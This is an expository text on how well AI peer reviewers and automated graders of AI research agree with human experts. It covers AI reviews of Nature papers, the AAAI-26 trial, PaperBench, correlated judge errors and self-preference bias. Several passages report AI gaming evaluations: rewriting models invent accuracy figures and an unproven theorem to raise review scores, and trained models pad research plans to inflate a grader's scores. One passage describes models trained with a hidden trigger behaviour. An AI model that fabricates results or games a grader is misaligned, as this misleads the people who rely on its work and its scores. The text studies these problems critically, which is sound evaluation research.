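Experts could check the trend by examining the code and papers from older and newer models without knowing which model produced them. If the experts' ratings rose by about as much as the Automated Reviewer's, it would be reasonable to use the reviewer for this comparison. They would have to repeat the check for much newer models, whose papers may contain errors that are harder to find.

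## Scientists' ratings of single criticisms in AI and human reviews

A reviewer can predict a committee's decision for the wrong reasons, for example by recommending rejection because of a flaw that doesn't exist. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore ignored verdicts and asked 45 scientists to rate each criticism in a review separately. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

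The journals had published the human reviews of these papers, and the manuscript versions the reviewers had read were online. Kim and colleagues split the reviews, up to three per paper, into single criticisms. They then had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. As an agent, each model could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except sites where it might find the published article or its reviews. Kim and colleagues told each model to include only significant criticisms, and at most five per paper. The human reviewers had no such limit and made about nine each.

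### Three scales and a combined score

A scientist from the paper's field first rated whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was correct, the scientist rated its significance as 2 for a point that would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 for a marginal point such as a typo, or 0 for a point that the reviewer should have left out. If it scored 1 or 2, the scientist also rated whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

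The averages for significance and evidence leave out incorrect criticisms. A reviewer who made nine false criticisms and one excellent one would have perfect averages on both scales, but only 10 percent of their criticisms would be fully positive. The combined score is therefore the most informative single figure.

After rating all the criticisms of a paper, the scientist chose the best and worst human reviews and marked which AI reviews were at least as good overall.

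| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | At least as good overall as the top-rated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | – |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% |

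All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human, but more of their correct criticisms were important. On the combined score, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by somewhere between 3 and 20 points. The other two models scored about the same as the top-rated human, and all three clearly beat the lowest-rated one.

GPT-5.2 did worse in the last column. In just over half of their assessments, the scientists thought the best human review was better overall, probably because it contained more useful points. They rated criticisms by top-rated humans as fully positive 544 times, and criticisms by GPT-5.2 only 259 times. An author who wants to know about as many real problems as possible would prefer the human review.

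Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter standard for the models. But it could equally raise the models' percentage scores, since a human who deleted the four weakest of nine criticisms would also score higher. A later test suggests that the limit matters little, at least for the newer GPT-5.4. When they raised it to 15, the model made twice as many criticisms, and an AI judge still rated about 95 percent of them as fully positive.

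The baseline favours the human reviewers because the scientists picked the best of up to three human reviews after rating them. An editor can't know in advance which reviewer will be the best.

### Human raters and flaws that nobody raised

Because the scientists rated each criticism individually, a model could get credit for finding something the human reviewers missed, which is impossible in a test that treats human reviews as the reference standard. About 26 percent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82 percent of these as correct and 48 percent as fully positive.

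But the scientists are human raters too, and they often disagreed. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms independently.

| Scale | Same rating | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 86% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 88% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues rely on Gwet's coefficient, which is high for correctness and evidence largely because most criticisms passed. Kappa shows that the scientists had trouble agreeing on which ones failed. For correctness, kappa was 0.47 on AI criticisms but only 0.12 on human ones, so the scientists hardly agreed on which human criticisms were wrong.

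Random disagreement of this kind would make a real difference between reviewers harder to detect but wouldn't create a false one, whereas bias could. The rating form showed which reviews were by AI, and those reviews had a distinctive format, quoting the paper and commenting on each quote. That format may have raised their scores on the evidence scale.

Newer blind comparisons suggest that bias in favour of AI isn't the whole explanation. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than unusually good reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. King and Worthington also cite two earlier studies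 with conflicting results. In one, human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Rating criticisms also can't reveal a flaw that no reviewer mentioned. A reviewer who makes one correct and important point but misses a fatal error gets a perfect score. The journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study doesn't show how well any reviewer recognises a paper that should be rejected.

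Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the scientists, so that newer models can be tested without another 469 hours of work. The judges they tried matched the first scientist's ratings about as often as the second scientist did. In the benchmark, 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms counted as fully positive, compared with 60 percent when scientists did the rating. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53 and 50 percent. The models seem to have written new reviews for the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points for one model and three for the other. The AI judge is probably much more lenient toward GPT-5.2's criticisms than the scientists were. An AI judge can therefore agree with scientists as often as they agree with each other and still give a misleading comparison between models.

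### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists could also add comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews into 16 types. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it.

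Another 46 comments were about harsh or unrealistic demands, and 37 were about models reporting something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction, with an equation, in its methods. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the models losing track of long documents. Adam and colleagues found a related problem in risk-of-bias ratings, where GPT-5-mini often treated missing information as a sign of bias.

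The 132 comments on strengths mostly praised work that takes people a lot of time. The largest group, 45, was about statistics and methods, and 28 were about reading the authors' code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist couldn't have made this criticism, because it reads only the paper.

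These counts show what the scientists noticed and chose to write about, so they are a poor guide to how often each error occurs.

### How far AI reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper, and corrected the totals for its estimated error rates. Criticisms matched in 20.9 percent of pairs from different AI models, 3.4 percent of pairs from different humans, and 5.1 percent of pairs from a human and a model.

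The sixfold difference between AI and human pairs overstates how much more the AI reviews repeat each other, because the human reviews were longer. Suppose two reviews share three criticisms. If each contains five criticisms, 3 of the 25 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 12 percent. If each contains nine, 3 of 81 match, or 4 percent.

Counting the criticisms that only one reviewer on a panel made is more informative. Kim and colleagues did this for 53 papers, each with three human and three AI reviews.

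| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Made by only one reviewer | Fully positive | Fully positive and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Of the criticisms from three AI reviewers, 24 percent were unique, compared with 45 percent of those from three humans. The real difference is probably larger, because GPT-5.4 sometimes reported matches where there were none, and each human criticism had more chances of a false match.

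Replacing one human with a model did not reduce the number of unique, fully positive criticisms (last column), and it gave the author fewer poor criticisms to read. Replacing all three humans cut that number by more than half, from 3.9 to 1.8. Part of the drop is due to the limit of five criticisms per model. The count also excludes any problem that two reviewers both found, although the author needs to hear about it at least once. An all-AI panel is therefore less useful than a human one, but the difference in usefulness is smaller than the drop in the count.

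Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that this kind of repetition is one of two reasons today's AI systems should not write reviews. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. The models also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 out of 10, compared with 4.3 from humans.

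The AI reviews also resembled each other in wording and content. On a text similarity scale where 1 means identical, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 and human reviews 0.81. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, the averages were 0.84 and 0.66, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain the difference. But the models all used the same prompt and format, which makes reviews more alike. The difference was much smaller among 75,800 real ICLR reviews, where people presumably used many prompts and models. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 if a detector had classified them as fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise.

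Two accurate reviewers would agree, so agreement isn't necessarily a fault. The low correlation between human scores is also partly noise, which has no value. Baumann and colleagues report that scores from AI-written reviews predicted ICLR's final decisions less well than scores from human reviews. But most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of more scores is more reliable. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank by more than half.

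### Why shared errors weaken a panel

Suppose three raters each get 20 percent of yes/no items wrong, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong on 10.4 percent of items if the raters' errors are independent, but on 20 percent, the same as a single rater, if all three make the same errors.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* raters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

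effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the raters' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a language test, so the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

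Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 when the correlation ρ is 0.39. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes on its three language tasks.

Choosing more varied models reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Because of shared errors, the panel of 21 models was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was still more accurate than any single member.

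None of these tasks involved judging research. Kim and colleagues' tests of AI judges offer closer evidence. When three models rated the significance of criticisms, agreement as measured by Gwet's coefficient was between 0.83 and 0.88 for pairs of models, but only between 0.43 and 0.55 for a model and a scientist. The models may not be wrong, since agreement between the scientists was only 0.44. But three models rating a criticism as important is hardly stronger evidence than one model doing so.

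The formula counts independent votes regardless of how good they are. Three people who voted by tossing coins would cast three independent votes but provide no useful information. So three noisy human reviewers aren't necessarily better than three models with similar errors. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews, while errors that the models share do not.

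### Scores that rise after automated rewriting

Shared weaknesses also make AI reviewers easier to exploit, because a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Baumann and colleagues tested this. They gave a model a paper's source text and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper to get a higher score. The model could not run new experiments. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale.

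On average, the rewriting models added about 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. They added about 34 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but the models had added a section reporting invented accuracy figures to one paper and a theorem without a proof to another.

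Some of the increase may be deserved, because clearer writing makes a paper better. Baumann and colleagues didn't have people score the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have been fooled too. But the invented results are hard to excuse, and they support the earlier concern that polished writing in AI-written papers may hide broken experiments. A reviewer that could run the code might notice that an experiment never took place.

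### The AAAI-26 trial

AAAI, a large AI conference, tested AI reviews on real submissions in 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system ran on GPT-5 and checked each paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

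The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and got 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

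Overall, 54 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey is weak evidence about review quality. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, so the survey covers at most 9 percent of the AI reviews.

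The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would lower the average for human reviews. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the ratings within each group, and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

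The second part of the evaluation addresses flaws that nobody raises. Biswas and colleagues used a model to plant weaknesses in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, making 783 altered versions with one planted weakness each. They then checked whether the review of each version identified the planted weakness. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

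| Type of planted weakness | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every type, which is good evidence that checking a paper in stages helps. The percentages are harder to interpret because many of the planted weaknesses weren't serious. Two people examined a random sample of 35 and agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer should point out. If the same share holds for all 783, the system could have found between about 43 percent and all of the serious ones.

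The test also included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found more. It doesn't penalise false alarms or long reviews either, and survey respondents objected to the length of the AI reviews. Scientists could rate the other criticisms in each review on Kim and colleagues' three scales, which would show how many false or trivial complaints an author must read to learn about one real error.

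## Automated graders of research done by AI agents

AI agents now rerun published experiments, search for scientific laws and propose research ideas, producing more work than people have time to check. Their developers therefore use other AI models to grade the work and treat the grades as a measure of how well AI does research. This grading is often harder than filling in a reporting checklist, because the grader may have to read a large codebase or judge an idea that nobody has tried.

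### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, without the original code. Each agent had to write the software and a script that runs the experiments. The researchers then ran the script on a fresh computer, which let them distinguish real output from numbers the agent had typed in.

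Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours. To make grading easier to automate, the researchers wrote a rubric for each paper in the form of a tree, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The top of the tree is the whole replication, which splits into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each of these final requirements, called a leaf, is graded pass or fail. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

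Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a rubric has one branch for the method, with a weight of 3, and one for the results, with a weight of 1. If an agent passes four of six equally weighted leaves on the method and none on the results, it scores 67 percent on the method and 0 percent on the results. Its replication score is (3 × 67 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50 percent.

The tree replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones, as the signalling questions in RoB 2 do. People have already set the requirements and their weights, so the grader only has to decide whether the agent met each requirement.

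### JudgeEval, the test of the grader

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, called JudgeEval, to choose a grader. They graded partial replications of five papers by hand, leaf by leaf, and compared several models' grades with their own.

| Grader | Accuracy | F1 score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 48% | 0.49 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
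| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper.

Starace and colleagues call this grader a reasonable stand-in for a human. But they treat the human grades as correct, so the test doesn't show whether a second expert, measured against those grades, would have scored 0.85 or 0.99.

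The grader's reliability also depends on the kind of leaf.

| Kind of leaf | What it requires | Number of leaves | o3-mini's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code seems to implement the method correctly | 3,674 | 0.72 |
| Execution | The experiment actually ran | 4,076 | 0.82 |
| Result match | The output shows the paper's result | 566 | 0.94 |

Agents did better on code development than on the other two kinds, so they earned many of their points where the grader is least reliable. A cheaper version of the benchmark uses only the code-development leaves and costs about $10 per paper to grade.

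Averaging over hundreds of requirements cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias. Suppose an agent truly meets 10 of 100 equally weighted requirements, and the grader is wrong on 17 percent of both the met and the unmet ones. On average, it will pass 8.3 of the met requirements and 15.3 of the unmet ones, for a score of about 24 percent instead of 10.

The real grader can't have wrongly passed requirements at this rate in weak submissions. When o3-mini was the agent, its average score was 2.6 percent, so the grader can't have wrongly passed more than 2.6 percent of the requirements by weight, on average. The rate is this low partly because a submission without a script automatically fails every execution and result-match leaf. The grader's error rate therefore varies with the quality of the work, and a rate measured on five partial replications may not hold for an agent that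 does much better or worse.

### Narrow questions and overall judgements

Later benchmarks use newer graders. *Idea2Plan*, from October 2025, tests graders on research plans written by AI. Two people answered yes/no rubric questions about 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements. *Idea2Plan* reports an F1 score of 0.937 for GPT-5, though every model it tested was too lenient.

GPT-5 came close to human performance without having helped to write the answer key. The two people agreed on 88.4 percent of the questions, so each would match the final answers about 94 percent of the time on average. The kappa of 0.768 implies that yes and no were about equally common, in which case F1 and accuracy should be similar.

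Agreement is much lower when graders have to judge a plan as a whole. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare pairs of research plans and gave the same guidelines to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The kappa between the three models' majority vote and the human consensus was 0.297. The plans and people were different, but one would expect lower agreement when the judgement is not first broken into narrow questions.

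Even the choice of grading options can greatly affect how well AI grades match human ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared human and AI grades of long reports written by research agents. The F1 scores were between 0.72 and 0.76 when graders could only pass or fail each requirement, and about 0.20 lower when they could also give partial credit.

Researchers can get a far higher figure by showing people the AI grades first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the grader's scores and reasoning on 254 requirements, also for research reports, and marked them "reasonable" rather than "unreasonable" 97.5 percent of the time. But a person may find a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one, and reading an argument for a score makes agreement more likely. Such a figure isn't comparable with agreement between people and models that graded separately.

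### Scientific laws, research reports and research ideas

Three studies from 2026 had people rate AI research without seeing the grader's ratings.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked agents to find formulas that explain scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini graded whether each formula respected known scientific constraints (validity) and how much of a hidden equation it recovered (structure). To test for memorization, a model wrote formulas without any data, and GPT-4.1 graded whether each had the same form as a published one.

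*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) used GPT-5.5 to pick the better of two reports written by an automated research system. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to score research ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness.

| Study and task | Sample | Human raters | Grader with humans | Humans with one another |
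|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Liu and colleagues, memorization | 135 formulas | 5 experts | Kappa 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues, validity | 892 checks on 135 formulas | 5 experts | Kappa 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues, structure | 135 formulas | 5 experts | Weighted kappa 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Artiles and colleagues, reports | 10 pairs | 50 people, 5 per pair | 68% | 58% |
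| Liu and colleagues, ideas | 72 ideas | 3 experts | Correlation 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.57 |

Agreement was highest on scientific laws, although the graders there were weaker models than GPT-6 Astra. The task probably matters more than the model here. A grader of structure is given the hidden equation and can run code to compare it with the agent's formula, while a grader of an idea's importance has no answer key.

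In all three studies, the graders seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The study of laws, however, compared the graders with the majority of five experts, which is easier to match than a single expert, and compared the experts with one another in pairs. Even so, the grader's kappa for validity only equalled that of the two experts who agreed least.

The weighted kappa for structure is high mainly because it gives generous credit for near misses. The grader chose the same level as the experts on only 66.7 percent of formulas, but was within one level on 98.5 percent. The five levels are 25 points apart. If the grader missed this often on one agent's formulas, always in that agent's favour, the agent's average score would be almost nine points too high. That is far more than the 0.4 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 (58.7 and 58.3), but less than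 GPT-6's 14-point lead over both.

Artiles and colleagues recruited their raters online and screened them for a graduate degree and relevant expertise. The raters had to choose one of two reports, so they would have agreed half the time by chance. Their 58 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.16, and the grader's 68 percent to about 0.36.

These figures don't establish that the grader is better than an expert. With five raters per pair and 58 percent agreement between them, a grader that always chose the majority's answer would match individual raters 72 to 78 percent of the time, simply because a majority vote is less noisy than a single vote. The 95 percent confidence interval for the grader's 68 percent is 54 to 80 percent, which includes the human figure. The grader agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well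 about one time in 18.

Artiles and colleagues used this grader for 224 comparisons to rank four ways of generating ideas. The top two methods had average rank percentiles of 0.633 and 0.574. Ten pairs are enough to show that the grader probably isn't useless, but too few to show that it can detect small differences.

The study of ideas offers the best evidence on how model strength affects grading, because Liu and colleagues compared five graders on the same 72 ideas. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest model, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. If they compared the graders with the average of the three experts, GPT-6 Astra was still slightly worse than a person, because experts who correlate with one another at 0.57 should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.67.

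Of the six qualities, soundness was the hardest for the experts and every grader to agree on, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra fell short of the agreement between experts. It is also the closest to what a risk-of-bias tool measures.

A second test suggests that the graders mistake detail for soundness. Liu and colleagues had AI agents expand short idea summaries into longer plans without changing the central idea. In one set, GPT-6 Astra's average soundness score rose from 3.58 to 4.12 out of 5, while its scores for contribution and importance fell slightly. The gain of 0.54 is almost as large as the 0.63 gap between the best and worst of the 11 systems they compared. Some of the gain may be deserved, since the agents could look up more evidence while writing. But a system that writes longer proposals could easily outrank one with sounder ideas.

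### Final scores built from several decisions

A grader can be right about most individual decisions and still give misleading final scores. For validity, Huang, Liu and colleagues found that the grader matched the experts on 92 percent of items, with about 6.6 items per formula. If the grader's errors were independent, it would get every item right for only about 58 percent of formulas (0.92^6.6). Small error rates added up in a similar way in LogiMed-RoB.

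One grading mistake usually changes the validity score only a little, because the score is the share of items a formula satisfies. But one item is whether the agent cheated, for example by storing a table of data values in place of a law. A formula that fails this item scores zero, so a grading mistake on it can change the score as much as mistakes on all the other items combined.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a way to make a language model describe a hidden behaviour trained into it, such as switching to French after a secret code word. Models sometimes describe a behaviour they don't have, which the researchers call hallucination. The researchers checked how well their main results held up when people rated the final labels.

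The automated graders labelled a response a hallucination if they judged first that it did not describe the true behaviour, and then that it described some other specific behaviour. By these labels, models hallucinated in 59 percent of responses with an older method and 29 percent with the new one.

Six raters (the first author, three volunteers and two AI models) then labelled a sample without seeing the graders' decisions. The sample contained more of the rare categories than the full data, so the researchers reweighted the results. For each category, they multiplied its share of the full data by the share of rater votes for "made up", then added the products. Suppose the grader marks 40 percent of responses as made up, and the raters label 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest as made up. The corrected rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38 percent.

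| Who decided | Older method | New method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated graders | 59% | 29% | 2.03 times |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 1.67 times |
| AI raters only | 60% | 37% | 1.62 times |
| Volunteers only | 51% | 40% | 1.27 times |

The new method was better by every count, but the graders overstated its advantage. Compared with the six raters' combined judgments, the graders got the older method's rate right but put the new method's rate too low. The kappa of 0.38 between the second grader and the raters' majority does not show which method benefited from the errors.

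The graders had also counted 420 responses in which a model trained to give false answers correctly described its behaviour in broad terms. Correction reduced this count far more than the previous result, to between about 110 and 150.

Even the corrected hallucination rates depend on the first grader's decision, which Kutsyk and Zieliński left unchanged in this calculation. In their sample, the human majority confirmed only 64 percent of the responses that this grader had accepted as true descriptions. Some of the remaining 36 percent may have been hallucinations, but the rate does not count them as hallucinations.

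Agreement also depended heavily on the choice of raters. On that first decision, the grader's kappa was 0.61 with the first author and 0.31 with the volunteers' majority opinion. The author knows the task best but has an interest in the result, although blinding reduces that problem. The volunteers had less at stake but may have misunderstood some responses, and they had a majority opinion on fewer than half of the responses.

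### Preference for a grader's own model family

A grader that favours models from its own developer can distort a ranking even if it agrees well with people overall. Higher scores for those models don't prove favouritism on their own, since the models may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with better performance.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids much of this problem by having different models rank the same answers to medical questions. Graders ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first place than graders from other families did. Part of this gap comes from graders preferring their own answers, which are included in each family's average. That preference was about the same with a detailed rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26).

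Not all models favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) links the preference to recognition, finding it especially strong when the grader identified a piece of code as its own.

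There is less evidence about research. In PaperBench, o3-mini gave its own replications the lowest average score of the six agents and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the highest, so any favouritism was small compared with the differences in quality. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), on replications in social science, used GPT-5 to check whether GPT-4o was inflating its own scores. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.403, so changing the grader can change the results considerably, whether or not favouritism is the reason. The benchmark's three human raters also agreed only moderately, at 0.591 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

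The published scores in *InsightPro* allow a rough check of whether a model favors its own research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores for its own ideas, averaged over contribution, importance, soundness and novelty, were about 0.45 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's scores for the same ideas. For ideas by the other four models, the gap was about 0.3 points. The extra 0.15 points could reflect a mild preference for its own work. But both graders also rated GPT-6 Astra's ideas the best, so the gap may be larger because Claude Opus 5.5 is more reluctant to give high scores.

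The comparison with human experts could not have revealed this preference, because GPT-6 Astra had written all 72 ideas in the sample. A grader that added half a point to everything GPT-6 Astra wrote would have had the same correlation with the experts. Researchers can detect favouritism only if the sample includes work by several models and they compare the grader's errors for each model. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk in their main results by separately reporting the scores from two graders made by different developers.

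Some graders may also favour AI writing over human writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), expert human writing scored an average of 3.4 under the initial rubrics, and a model's writing scored 7.6. After the researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for creating rubrics, the scores were 5.0 and 2.7. They chose the revisions to put the human writing ahead, so the new scores don't prove that it was better, but they do show that changing the instructions alone can reverse a ranking.

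### When systems learn to score well

Researchers usually validate a grader on ordinary outputs, then use it to choose the best outputs or to train a better system. Both uses make the original agreement figure less reliable.

Suppose a researcher uses a grader to pick the best of 100 ideas, and the grader's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.59, as GPT-6 Astra's did. The top idea's score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the relationship between the scores is linear, experts will on average place that idea only about 1.5 standard deviations above their own average (0.59 × 2.5). Choosing this way still finds a better idea than choosing at random, but the grader's score overstates how much better. The top idea in a large pool usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because it has features that the grader overrates.

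Training on a grader's scores can do more damage because it changes the outputs being graded. A grader that rewards detail may often be right about ordinary research plans, but a model trained on its scores can learn to add detail that doesn't improve the plan, much as an AI system can write a polished paper about a broken experiment.

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, to write research plans, with an unchanged copy of the same model as the grader. For each research goal, the grader had ten requirements taken from a published paper and seven general guidelines, and the reward was the share of requirements met. They expected training to make the plans longer, so they penalised any plan over 750 words. They also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade the plans, but didn't use its scores for training.

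Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about 120 training steps only the training grader's kept rising. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the training grader's scores. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude's fell.

Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 and had 25 experts compare its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time, so training against an imperfect grader can help. But on feasibility, which includes avoiding unnecessary steps, they preferred its plans only 36 percent of the time. The plans had become worse on feasibility even before the two graders' overall scores diverged.

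Better rubrics can delay the problem. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that models trained on initial rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly. Models trained on rubrics refined using strong and varied answers kept their gains for much longer. Tuning the grader has risks, though. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a grader adjusted on ten cases came to fit those cases rather than human judgement in general.

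Developers can use another grader to tell when to stop training, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues could use a stronger model for this because the model they trained was small. They note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader and would need human experts. The experts would have to rate work the system produced after training, because the first grader's agreement with experts on earlier work is weak evidence of agreement on outputs that training has changed.

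## A statistical test for replacing a human rater

A fixed pass mark for AI raters, like the thresholds Cochrane uses for finding studies, doesn't account for how much people disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that bases the pass mark on the human raters. Roughly, a model passes if it matches a group of people about as well as a member of the group matches the others.

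### The steps of the test

The test needs several people and a model to rate the same items separately.

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same rating as the model, and the share who gave the same rating as the person left out. For numerical scores, the test uses the typical distance between scores instead.
2. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. Let ρ(human) be the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
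3. Choose a margin, ε, by which the model may fall short because it is cheaper. Then test whether the gap between the two shares is smaller than the margin:

   d = ρ(human) − ρ(model)

   t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

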